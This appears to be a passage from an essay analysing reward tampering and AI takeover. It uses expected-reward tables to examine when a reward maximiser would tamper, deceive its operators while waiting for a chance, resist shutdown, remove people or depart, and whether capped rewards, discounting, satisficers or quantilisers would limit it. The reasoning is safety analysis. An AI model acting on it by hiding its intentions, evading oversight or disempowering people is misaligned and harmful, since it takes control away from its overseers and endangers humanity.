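The Lebowski theorem is about how hard it is to reach a high reward by different routes, but a reward maximiser would compare the total reward from each. Suppose the button agent can earn its presses honestly, with the button down in nine steps out of ten and a hazard of 0.001 per step. If it tampers while people can still intervene, they are likely to notice and shut it down, so the hazard rises to 0.02. If it tampers when they can't intervene, the hazard falls to 0.0001. The expected total reward is the reward per step divided by the hazard.

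| Plan | Reward per step | Hazard per step | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn presses honestly | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 |
| Tamper while people can intervene | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Tamper when people can't intervene | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

With these numbers, tampering and stopping there is the worst plan. If a failed attempt to shut people out earns nothing, the agent does better to behave honestly unless its chance of success is above 9%. The optimistic case requires people to tolerate the tampering. If they left the agent running and the hazard stayed at 0.001, it could tamper, do nothing else and expect 1,000 points. It would then try to shut people out only if the odds justified the risk.

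### Why an agent would come to maximise the signal

Ring and Orseau assume that a reward agent pursues the number it receives, while designers hope it will pursue what that number represents. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent may notice the difference and choose to pursue the number.

An article in The Conversation illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits two hypotheses, that its reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then gets the number on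 the paper as its reward, which rules out the hypothesis about the box, and from then on it maximises the number the camera sees.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts suggested that operators could prevent this by holding up some pieces of paper themselves and telling the agent not to count them. Cohen replied that the correction must also reach the agent through some signal, such as a button that means "ignore this reward". The agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing that button. This hypothesis still fits all the evidence, though it is a little more complicated than the original one. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough complications of this kind would make an agent disregard it. More generally, Cohen and his co-authors argue that an agent may conclude that what satisfied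 us was the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

The full argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
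4. Tests are cheap.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen doesn't claim that these assumptions hold for every system. A chess program would probably be overwhelmingly biased toward "I get reward for winning", which is far simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that records wins. It would also struggle to run a test, since it can only move pieces. For an agent that counts only its next five rewards, one test could use up much of the time that matters to it. Cohen has also deliberately designed an agent that doesn't plan in the rational way described, so he regards that assumption as likely rather than certain.

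The agent also might not want to run the test. *AGI and Wireheading* describes an AI whose designers reward it for making money. It first learns to want money, and only much later discovers that a memory address holds its reward. It could overwrite the address to see what happens. But it wants money, and it might foresee that overwriting the address would make it stop earning. It might still overwrite the address by accident or out of curiosity, but not because it was planning well.

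When the hosts of Hear This Idea raised a similar objection, Cohen replied that some agents can't settle their goals early. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another must work out what counts as success in each. It has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Neither argument settles whether advanced systems will fix on what they want during early training or keep inferring it from their rewards. The case for expecting tampering is much stronger if they keep inferring it.

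### A fortress around the camera

An agent that maximises the number the camera sees could show it a piece of paper with a 1 on it, but would also need to guarantee that nothing ever disturbs the paper. Bach's AI would put up the paper and do nothing more. Cohen and colleagues argue that more energy can always reduce the risk of something damaging the camera, whether an asteroid, cosmic rays or people. The agent would therefore compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, including the energy people need to grow food.

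The improvements the AI sought might be tiny. In Cohen's example, an agent raises its chance of getting the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. At one point per second, a million years would yield about 32 trillion points. If failure meant losing them all, the improvement would add about 28 million points to the agent's expected total.

One of the podcast's hosts raised something close to the Lebowski theorem with Cohen, asking why an agent that could build a defence against comets wouldn't simply change a line of its own code. Cohen answered that overwriting the memory cell would give the agent the maximum reward only until people shut it down, perhaps the next day. To keep the reward, it would also have to do the difficult work of keeping people away from the computer.

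The claim that more energy *always* helps goes further than the rest of the argument, since collecting energy could still provoke a rival. The assumption that the agent wins every winnable contest largely removes this worry, but it also limits the conclusion to agents far more capable than their opponents. Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would cause a smaller version of the same disaster, because people would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor way to get reward.

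He also doesn't think it would help to have other reward-maximising AIs stand guard. A very advanced agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two evenly matched agents would also have little to fight about, because one system for deflecting comets would protect both their rewards. Reward maximisers can look harmless because the maximum takes few resources to provide, but this also makes them easy for another AI to win over.

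### Waiting for the opportunity

An advanced AI might work out that tampering would increase its reward, even if developers watch it so closely during training that it never gets the chance to try. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper, points out that people can see how such exploits would lead to reward, and there is no principled reason an advanced AI couldn't see it too.

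*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI trained with rewards to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once grown, the grizzly realises that it can take the fish from its trainer. Similarly, an AI that understood its own training could see that every past success ended with a high number in a particular memory location. By writing the number itself, it would get the maximum reward at every step, even when nobody had asked it to do anything.

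It could also predict that people would stop the tampering if they noticed. It would therefore need to protect its computer and its supply of electricity and spare parts, which might mean controlling much of the economy. Until it had a workable plan for that, its best policy would be to preserve itself, gather power and deceive people about its intentions. With the numbers in the table above, the agent would earn its presses honestly at least until its chance of shutting people out passed 9%, and during that time its operators could easily mistake it for a safe system.

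Michael Cohen is an author of both papers, and the later one cites the 2022 paper for the claim that tampering is optimal, so it isn't independent support for the earlier argument. Bengio and colleagues also describe their takeover scenario as speculative. They add an account of how the AI would behave before a takeover, when good behaviour would be weak evidence that it was content with the reward people gave it.

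### Could the agent disable itself?

An agent that tampers with its own reward has no clear reason to stop there. It could also alter its expectations so that it predicted a 100% chance of keeping its reward forever. This would be far easier than actually protecting itself, and it would leave the agent with no motive to guard anything, so people could then switch it off.

The agent would judge a change to its own beliefs by its present expectations. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will disconnect it tomorrow, and it considers editing itself to believe that the chance is zero. By its present estimate, the chance after the edit is still at least 50%, and probably higher, because the edited agent would take no precautions. The edit therefore doesn't increase the reward it expects, whereas overwriting the reward does, because the agent really would receive a higher number.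 This difference comes from the way the agent chooses its actions, so designers don't need to add a safeguard to produce it.

That deals with deliberate changes, but an agent that understands itself poorly could still disable itself by mistake. It might notice that a value in some program always matches its reward, and rewrite the program to keep the value high without realising that the program was its own. Cohen notes that a more advanced agent, once almost certain of getting the maximum forever, would have a lot to lose by tinkering with its computer. It could also arrange protection first. A comment beneath *The Lebowski Theorem* describes an AI that builds a second AI to maximise its reward, and so stays at the maximum "until the sun burns out". Even if the original AI then broke down, the second might go on guarding it.

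Even if most reward maximisers would disable themselves, their builders would discard the disabled AIs as useless and try other designs until one worked. Each failure might be harmless, but the builders would in effect be searching for an AI that doesn't disable itself when it has the chance. The failures would cause some delay, and a spectacular failure might serve as a warning.

### Agents that would refuse to tamper

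Omohundro expected advanced AIs to go to some trouble to avoid wireheading. His example in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win. The machine keeps a tally of its wins in memory and could raise the tally directly. Like the utility maximiser that counted blue objects, it rejects this plan, because raising the tally wins no games, and it tries to protect the tally from interference. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

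Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him, both of which he values now. He proposes giving AIs a model-based utility function, which scores the state of the world in the agent's model rather than its raw inputs. This matters because Ring and Orseau also studied a goal-seeking agent whose goal depended only on its observations, and it used the delusion box to produce observations that counted as success. Hibbard's approach requires an accurate model, but he thinks an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

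Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed the literature and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of capability. It might arise in only one part of such a machine, the part that selects plans. That part could become so good at getting high ratings from the part that evaluates plans that it began choosing plans to inflate later ratings. This would require the selecting part to optimize for future ratings, though, and designers could train it to optimize only for the quality of the current decision.

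*The Lebowski Theorem* offers two replies on Bach's behalf. The first is that a machine rewarded for a tally has no reason to pursue what the tally was meant to measure. This is true of a reward maximiser but not of Omohundro's chess machine, which never valued the tally. The second is that a machine that understands so well what winning at chess means should also understand an instruction to avoid catastrophe, which would make alignment easy. But an agent can understand an instruction without following it. The chess machine rejects the hack because its utility function measures wins, and it could understand catastrophes while giving them no weight. Designers would have to put the concern for catastrophe into the function correctly, and the essay notes that a single failure could be enough for disaster.

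The chess machine refuses to tamper and keeps working on chess, but Omohundro (2016) points out in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off. In one respect it is more dangerous than the agent that tampers, because it can always win another game and so would have a use for more computers even if nothing threatened it.

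## Would an AI be harmless once it already held great resources?

Some people accept that a reward maximiser would seize its button but doubt that it would go on to hurt anyone. The button agent has a simpler goal than Omohundro's chess machine, which always has another game to win, and it could plausibly hold everything it needs: the button, a computer to run on, and enough power for both.

### The case for expecting peace

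They argue that an agent that wants its button down would compete with few others, because it can use only the button and some of its own hardware. A machine that makes paperclips, by contrast, can use every atom on Earth, so it competes with everybody. If people pose no threat to the button, the agent gains nothing by attacking them. If they do, it could keep doing the work they gave it so that they have no reason to interfere.

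If even that seemed too risky, the agent could load the button, a large battery and a minimal version of itself onto a spacecraft, abandon the rest, and head for the empty space between galaxies, where nobody would bother to follow. On this view, exterminating humanity would be a waste, because it might fail and would use energy that could have kept the button pressed.

The most direct reply is that other AIs could still threaten it. People who have built one superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, can build another, and the next one might be a paperclip maker that wants the atoms in the button. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Instrumental Convergence*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (a different text from Gallow's draft of almost the same name). They say a new superintelligence would urgently need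 to stop people from building competitors because it doesn't control when they might do so, and that this pressure might make it act too early.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to want the universe to itself, so that it doesn't have to divide the resources. But they link this to preferences that can never be fully satisfied, and the button agent's preference might be fully satisfiable. It could share the universe with any number of other AIs that were certain to leave its button alone.

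Another reply is that batteries run down. Suppose the agent gets 1 point per step, faces a hazard h, and carries enough energy for T steps. Its expected reward is then

(1 − (1 − h)ᵀ)/h

With a hazard of 0.0001, energy for 1,000 steps gives the agent about 952 points, and energy for 50,000 steps gives about 9,933. The ceiling is 10,000, so an even larger battery would add almost nothing. But if the agent cuts its hazard to 0.00001, the ceiling rises to 100,000 and the 50,000-step battery yields only about 39,000, so better protection makes a bigger battery more useful.

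The agent would have reason to keep collecting energy even if it tried to take only what it needed for the rest of the universe's lifetime. For this agent, the universe ends when its usable energy runs out, and collecting more now postpones that. The physics of the very distant future is also uncertain, and an agent that doesn't know whether it will need more energy has a reason to gather some while it investigates.

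The agent's computing speed could also matter. If it receives a reward at each step of its own computation, it can get more reward per year by computing faster, which generally takes more power. A slow computer on a spacecraft might then give the agent the longest life but not the most reward.

Whether an agent would have any use for a long life or a fast computer depends on what it maximises. If it maximises a total stored in memory, it could set that total to what an eternity of rewards would produce, and it would then need neither. A strict reward maximiser maximises the rewards it receives, one per step, and changing the total doesn't give it any more of them.

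Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the plans of an agent that is certain to survive, but it can reverse the plans of one that might not. So far, a pressed button has been worth 1 and a released one 0. Suppose they are worth 0 and −1 instead, so that pressing the button relieves something like an itch, and that an agent that no longer exists gets 0. Being destroyed is then as good for the agent as having the button pressed forever, and better than any future in which someone might release it, so the agent has no reason to protect itself.

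### Staying, removing people or departing

Hazards make it easier to see where the two sides disagree. The figures below are invented, purely as an illustration.

The agent already controls its button and gets 1 point per step. If it leaves people alone, it faces a hazard h₁ of 0.001 per step, of which 0.0004 comes from people who might disconnect it, 0.0005 from rival AIs those people might build, and 0.0001 from accidents. The agent can expect 1/h₁, or 1,000 points.

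If the agent removes people as a threat, only the accidents remain, so the hazard falls to h₂ = 0.0001. But the attempt carries a one-off chance q that the agent loses everything, so it is worth (1 − q)/h₂. As with seizing a power station, the attempt is worthwhile when q is below 1 − h₂/h₁, which is 0.9 here.

Departure carries a one-off risk d, because the launch might fail or people might shoot the spacecraft down. Afterwards the agent faces a hazard h₃, so departing is worth (1 − d)/h₃. Suppose d is 0.05 and h₃ is 0.0002. Of this hazard, 0.00015 comes from accidents, more than on Earth because repairs are harder in space, and 0.00005 comes from pursuit by a rival AI.

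| Plan | One-off chance of losing everything | Hazard per step afterwards | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Depart | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 4,750 |
| Remove people who can resist only weakly | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 7,000 |
| Remove people who can resist strongly | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 4,000 |

With these numbers, the agent prefers removal to departure when q is below 0.525. It would attack people who could resist only weakly and leave if they could resist strongly. So departure can be the best plan, as the optimists say, but staying peacefully is the worst plan in the table.

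The ranking depends on facts about the world that nobody knows yet:

- **How likely an attack is to fail.** Those who expect an attack think that a superintelligence would run almost no risk in fighting people. If many weaker AIs were guarding the resources it needed, q could be much higher.
- **Whether people could build a rival.** If they couldn't, leaving them alone would be worth 2,000 points and departing about 6,333. The agent would then prefer removal to departure only if q was below about 0.37.
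- **How safe space is for a machine without a factory.** If h₃ were 0.001, departing would be worth 950 points, slightly less than staying.
- **Whether speed counts.** If the spacecraft's small computer collected rewards at a tenth of the speed, departing would be worth 475 points.

An agent that left would also leave behind most of the useful matter within reach. *On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years of Earth, and that the next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away. The essay cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is contained in its mass. An agent that benefited from more computing would therefore have a strong reason to use the Sun before leaving.

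It might also combine the plans. If it could remove people at little risk, it could do that first and then depart with far more energy than it would otherwise have. Or it could send its button away and leave a second machine behind to stop anyone from building a rival.

An AI could remove people as a threat without killing them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could take away humanity's ability to build competing AIs, or become so strong that no later superintelligence could even inconvenience it, though they doubt that this is always possible. If the agent's defences were so good that people added only 0.000005 to its hazard, it would prefer attacking people to leaving them alone only if q was below about 5%. That low threshold is somewhat reassuring, but an agent with defences that good would probably also have a very low q.

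### Harm before, harm on purpose and harm as a by-product

Optimists claim that an agent with enough resources would have no reason to attack anyone, but this covers only deliberate harm after it has acquired them. Even if they are right, the agent could harm people while acquiring those resources, and later as a side effect of using land, energy or matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe how they expect a superintelligence to get its resources. The AI avoids alarming anyone while it hides copies of itself, perhaps in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It hires people who don't know about one another for small, harmless-looking tasks. Eventually it has its own factories, which might spread across the floor of shallow seas, and it makes sure nobody can set off a nuclear weapon near them. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect it to prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because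 less can go wrong in a week.

Their AI has open-ended goals and would go on to claim the stars. The button agent might stop earlier, but almost everything on the list before that point is about security, which the button agent also needs. By the time it had enough to be harmless, it would already have disarmed everyone who could threaten it. (If developers simply gave the agent what it wanted, it wouldn't need to seize anything. That is a separate proposal, and it depends on the agent being satisfied with what they can offer.)

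By-product harm needs no motive. If a data centre takes a river's water to cool its computers, the farms downstream dry up even if no one at the data centre knows they exist. The scale of such harm depends on how much the agent uses. An agent that runs on one small generator would hardly affect anyone, but one that accepts Cohen and colleagues' argument that more energy always gives a little more protection could use as much energy as it can get.

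### When an agent strips a region it doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to work out when an agent would leave part of the universe alone. They split the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources can be energy, matter or technologies.

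The agent is a utility maximiser. Its utility is a sum with one term for the final state of each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The AI follows whichever possible strategy gives the highest total reward. If nothing that happens in a region changes its contribution to that total, the AI is indifferent to what happens there. This might be true of the region where people live.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that uses up no resources permanently and produces some new resource. They have in mind things like building solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. If a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and it needs only resources the agent would otherwise leave idle, then at least one of the agent's best strategies includes it. This result is weak, because equally good strategies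 may leave the region alone.

A stronger theorem applies if the agent could achieve more elsewhere with the region's resources than it ever could without them. In that case, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The same is true of an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

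Suppose people live in a region that contains the bits 0110. The agent is indifferent to that region but cares about another, which contains 0000. It starts with no energy. If it leaves the people's region alone, it can burn two of the bits in the region it cares about and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in the people's region, it can turn all four bits in the region it cares about into 1s, for a score of 4. The best strategy therefore destroys everything in the people's region, even though the agent isn't hostile to them.

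People are not much better off if the agent cares about their region in the same way as its own. It turns the bits there into 1s or burns them for energy, leaving at most one 0, which would suit people only if they liked a region in that state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent would rearrange our region if it cared about it in the wrong way, and strip it if it didn't care.

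The button agent is a harder case. Suppose its utility is 1 if the button is down at the end and 0 otherwise, and it can keep the button down with the resources it already has. Extra resources then can't improve its score, so only the weak theorem applies. Some optimal strategies strip the people's region and others don't, and the agent's objective doesn't favour either kind.

This is the strongest support the model offers optimists, but it depends on the model leaving out chance. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so an asteroid or a rival can't surprise it. If the model included even a small hazard that more resources would reduce, the agent would do strictly better by taking them, unless taking them created a larger hazard.

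Benson-Tilsen and Soares also discuss the common reply that there is far more energy elsewhere. They grant that it may be easier to cool computers in space or to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but an agent that can collect energy there can also collect it on Earth. Anyone claiming that the agent would leave Earth alone has to show that stripping Earth would take more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things and their remains. People already profit from these resources with much cruder technology.

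Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are easy to prove, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. Their agent finds the best strategy without any effort, and it exists outside the universe, so nothing it does can damage its own hardware. They say we can therefore learn little from the model about which strategies a real, limited system would find.

### An AI that needs people

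In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Neyer (2022) worries that the model leaves out breakdowns. A real AI would run on fragile parts that it couldn't repair by itself. It would need replacement chips, the factories that make them, and the trade routes that supply those factories. It wouldn't fully understand this supply chain, so it might destroy something it depended on by stripping a region that seemed useless. Neyer suggests that such an AI could be extremely gentle, because looking after the people around it might be its least risky option.

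He had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, where he learned how hard it is to get a robot to plug an optical cable back in reliably. People can do that, and they can also debug software, repair themselves and reproduce, each using about 90 watts. He argues that an AI that already had a worldwide supply chain run by people would be taking a foolish risk by replacing it.

Neyer's concern could reverse the comparison between leaving people alone and removing them. If the agent's accident hazard rose from 0.0001 to 0.002 without people to do repairs, removing them would be worth at most 500 points, even if it was certain to succeed, while leaving them alone would be worth 1,000.

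In the comments, Richard Ngo accepts this as a good argument against "suddenly killing humans", but he thinks an AI could gradually automate people's work. Human labour is cheap now but may not always be the cheapest option, and automation also reduces people's influence over the future. He adds that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people rather than treating them gently. Neyer agrees that this is a risk but asks how an AI could enslave everyone without a single world government. He suggests watching for a sealed data centre that repairs itself, which would show that the AI no longer needed us.

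Another commenter, Donald Hobson, thinks the AI would depend on people only briefly. It could pose as the chief executive of a small robotics company and have self-replicating machines built somewhere remote. These could work ten times slower than people and still be adequate if they were reliable. The AI would then no longer need human workers, who take years to train and would need shielding from its nuclear reactors. Hobson also finds it odd that Neyer's AI would trust people, whose goals differ from its own, but worry that a copy of itself might become a competitor.

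Aaro Salosensaari agrees with Neyer about copies. Two copies would receive different information and might disagree, and one could pretend to cooperate while trying to hijack the other's resources. The AI would have to make sure a copy still shared its goals, which is much like the problem people have with AI.

Neyer's argument is more convincing about the near future than about the long run. A reward maximiser has a good reason to keep people alive and working for as long as it can't maintain itself. But it also has a reason to end that dependence, because human workers might stop cooperating.

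### The price of sunlight

In a 2024 post, Yudkowsky argued against the idea that an AI that no longer needed people might still spare them because doing so would use so few of its resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, republished the post (MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*). He was replying to enthusiasts for rapid AI progress who say that the solar system is large enough for a superintelligence to leave Earth alone.

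Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that catches all of its light. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a hole in the shell. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so the AI would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77.18. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault would refuse if you asked him for that amount.

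The comparison shows that a low price isn't itself a reason to pay. But Arnault presumably spends $77 on things he cares about only slightly, so his refusal doesn't show how an AI would treat something it valued a little. A reader commenting on the forum version of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion as worded, that superintelligences that don't care about people won't spare them the sunlight. That conclusion leaves open whether they would care, and a very faint preference for human survival could be enough when sparing the sunlight would take so little of their resources. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the preference would only have to outweigh the gain from closing the hole, although it would also have to be for the sort of world in which people can live.

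A pure reward maximiser doesn't have even a faint preference of this kind. Suppose it expects the million years of reward in Cohen's example, at one point per second, and its expected reward is proportional to its energy. Earth's share of the sunlight is then worth about 14,000 points, or four hours of reward. The deaths of eight billion people don't count in the agent's calculation, so it would take the sunlight unless something else outweighed those four hours.

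However, four hours in a million years is so little that the agent would do better to leave the hole open if closing it added more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to its chance of losing everything. The sunlight could also be worth much less to the button agent than this estimate, because each extra unit of energy probably protects the button less than the one before. We can't work out what such an agent would do just from how little it would lose by leaving the hole open, because very small considerations could change its decision.

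A superintelligence might find life on Earth interesting enough to keep the planet as a kind of museum. A reward maximiser would do so only if studying living things helped it protect its reward, and even then it might learn as much from a few samples and good records.

Perhaps people could also trade with the AI for their sunlight, by doing whatever work they were least bad at. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. With trade, Freedonia can make all 60 buns and 15 of the hot dogs in 25 hours, while Sylvania makes the other 45 hot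 dogs in 45 hours.

Yudkowsky replies that Ricardo's law didn't keep horses out of the glue factory once there were cars. The law compares trade only with no trade, so it doesn't rule out robbery being more profitable. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land and run it with machines that made 1,000 hot dogs an hour, it would gain more than by trading to save one hour of work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in their model, where the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would.

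### Safety without control

An agent that took over wouldn't be benign, even if it never hurt anybody again, because people would no longer control their own affairs. Suppose that, as the optimists expect, the agent has its button, lets sunlight through and attacks no one after the takeover. Most people might live much as they do now, but they couldn't switch the agent off, change what it is rewarded for or undo a mistake in its design. If rival AIs remained a danger to the button, the agent would also have to decide who could own powerful computers and what they could do with them.

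People's safety would also depend on how dangerous the agent thought they were, and they would be safest if they never became capable enough to threaten it. The well-defended agent faces a hazard of 0.000105 with people around and 0.0001 without them, so it leaves them alone unless an attack has less than about a 5% chance of failure. If a new invention raised the hazard people posed to 0.0001, the total would be 0.0002, and the agent would prefer an attack to continued peace at any chance of failure below 50%.

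The agent might want people around and still not be good for them. The AGI in *Reward button alignment* wants its button pressed, much as an addict wants a drug. If training had also made it want a person to do the pressing, it might keep someone alive for that purpose, but it would have no reason to let them stop.

People would keep control of their future only if the agent left, took little with it and didn't interfere again. They would have lost an expensive machine but could build another, and that possibility is the agent's strongest reason to interfere.

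## Would a capped reward or a short horizon make the AI limit itself?

Designers might try to weaken the button agent's motive for interfering with people by capping its reward or shortening its horizon.

### An agent that wants only a 1

The button agent's reward is already capped at 1 point per step, but a stricter cap would limit its total reward. For example, an agent could get a single reward, either 1 or 0, and value nothing else. Its expected reward would equal its probability of getting the 1, so it would maximise that probability.

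A capped reward removes one incentive for an agent to take over its reward channel. A large penalty may not deter an ordinary reward maximiser from doing so, because once in control, it could award itself far more than the penalty took away. An agent that cares only about getting a 1 gains nothing from a bigger number. But the cap has to apply to how the agent values rewards, not just to the numbers the designers send. If they send 0s and 1s to an agent that would value a million more highly, it still gains by seizing the channel and sending itself a million.

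Even with the cap in the right place, the agent takes control whenever that makes a reward of 1 more likely. If its chance is 0.95 with people in charge and 0.97 after a takeover, it takes over for that small gain, no matter how much harm this does. If a takeover would lower its chance to 0.94, it leaves people in charge. The operators can influence both numbers. If they wrongly give a 0 to one good piece of work in twenty, they create a 5% chance of missing the reward, which a takeover could remove. They can also make an attempt less attractive by getting better at stopping takeovers.

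In a well-known example, an AI's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It makes and counts them, but it can't be certain of the count because its camera might be faulty or its memory wrong, so it checks again. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 100 at first and each check catches nine mistakes in ten, the remaining chance is about 1 in 1,000 after one check and 1 in 100 million after six, but it never reaches zero. If the AI loses nothing by checking, it keeps doing it, and it has a reason to acquire more cameras and computers to check more thoroughly.

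The usual reply is that checking does carry a risk. If the AI took over a factory to build better cameras, people might destroy both it and the paperclips. If the chance of that was 1 in a million, the AI would have no reason to take the factory once its remaining doubt fell below 1 in a million, which takes five checks. This is a good reply as long as a takeover carries some risk, but an AI certain to win would have no reason to stop.

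The AI also needs to have something to lose. If it wants only to have made 32 paperclips at some time, nobody can undo that afterward, so it has little to lose from resistance. A deadline helps, because an AI that wants 32 paperclips in a tray at noon gains nothing by checking them at one o'clock. Asking for 32 paperclips every day would give it later batches to lose, but it would then want to keep operating and would have the same reasons as the button agent to protect itself.

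### Looking less far ahead

Without discounting, the button agent's expected reward was 1/h. With a discount factor γ below 1, each further point counts γ(1 − h) times as much as the one before, because the agent has to both survive another step and wait for it. The total becomes

1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

The table shows what complete security would be worth to an agent with a hazard of 0.01. The second-to-last column gives the highest risk of losing everything that the agent would take to try to remove the hazard. The last column gives the longest time it would go without reward while building defences that were sure to work.

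| Discount factor | Expected reward now | Expected reward with no hazard | Highest acceptable risk | Longest unpaid spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 10 | 8% | less than 1 step |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 50% | 34 steps |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 1,000 | 91% | 216 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.0 | 10,000 | 99% | 454 steps |

The agent in the top row gains so little from perfect security that it wouldn't give up one step of reward for it, while the agent in the bottom row would risk almost anything for it. Both receive the same rewards in the same world, so the difference comes entirely from the discount factor.

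A low discount factor only reduces the agent's interest in distant threats. If people are about to unplug the agent, with a 0.5 chance of shutdown per step, it can expect about 1.8 points at γ = 0.9. It could expect 10 if it removed that hazard, so it would try even with up to about an 82% chance of failure. It would also take over if it could do so quickly and safely, and a very capable agent might need only a few steps.

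The length of the horizon in real time depends on how long each step lasts. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward 22 steps away counts for about a tenth as much as an immediate one. That is 22 seconds away if each step lasts a second, and 22 years if each lasts a year.

Discounting doesn't set a date at which the agent stops expanding. The agent discounts the drawbacks of an expansion a thousand years from now about as heavily as the benefit that follows, so an expansion that would be worthwhile today is still worthwhile then if circumstances haven't changed.

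A short horizon also makes the agent less useful. With γ at 0.9, a project that yields 100 points after 100 steps has a discounted value of about 0.003 points at the start, so the agent would choose almost any immediate reward over it.

### Accepting less than the best plan

Designers could also replace the maximiser with a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected reward reaches a set threshold. In the earlier comparison, the button agent could expect 900 points from honest work and 10,000 from tampering once people couldn't intervene. With a threshold of 800, both plans qualify and the rule doesn't favour either, but if the threshold is 950, only the takeover qualifies.

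To make a satisficer safe, designers would have to know how much reward harmless plans can earn and set the threshold below that. They would also have to make the agent consider harmless plans first and stop at the first one that qualifies. Even then, they would need to rule out delegation. A satisficer might easily pass the threshold, with little work, by renting a server, copying its own program without the part that makes it stop at "good enough", and leaving the copy to maximise reward.

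Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisation, a more precise version of the same idea. Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes an AI that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser would instead pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of the trades that human traders make.

Suppose one human trade in 10 million causes a crash. A quantiliser with f at 1% can make any given trade at most 100 times as often as people do, so each of its trades has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash. It reaches that limit only if every crash-causing trade is among the top 1%. As with errors in the scores, if the trusted actions have an average harm of C and no action's harm is below zero, the quantiliser's average harm is at most C/f. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may always pick a trade that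 causes a crash.

The guarantee depends on the trusted actions being safe enough. If people cause a disaster once in 1,000 actions, a quantiliser with f at 0.1% might cause one every time. The guarantee also covers only one draw. A disastrous plan might have three steps, each of which people take one time in 10,000, so by chance they would complete it once in a trillion attempts. A quantiliser that draws each step separately with f at 1% could take each one up to 1 time in 100 and complete the plan up to once in a million attempts. Designers can avoid this by having it draw whole plans, but then they need a trusted set of plans.

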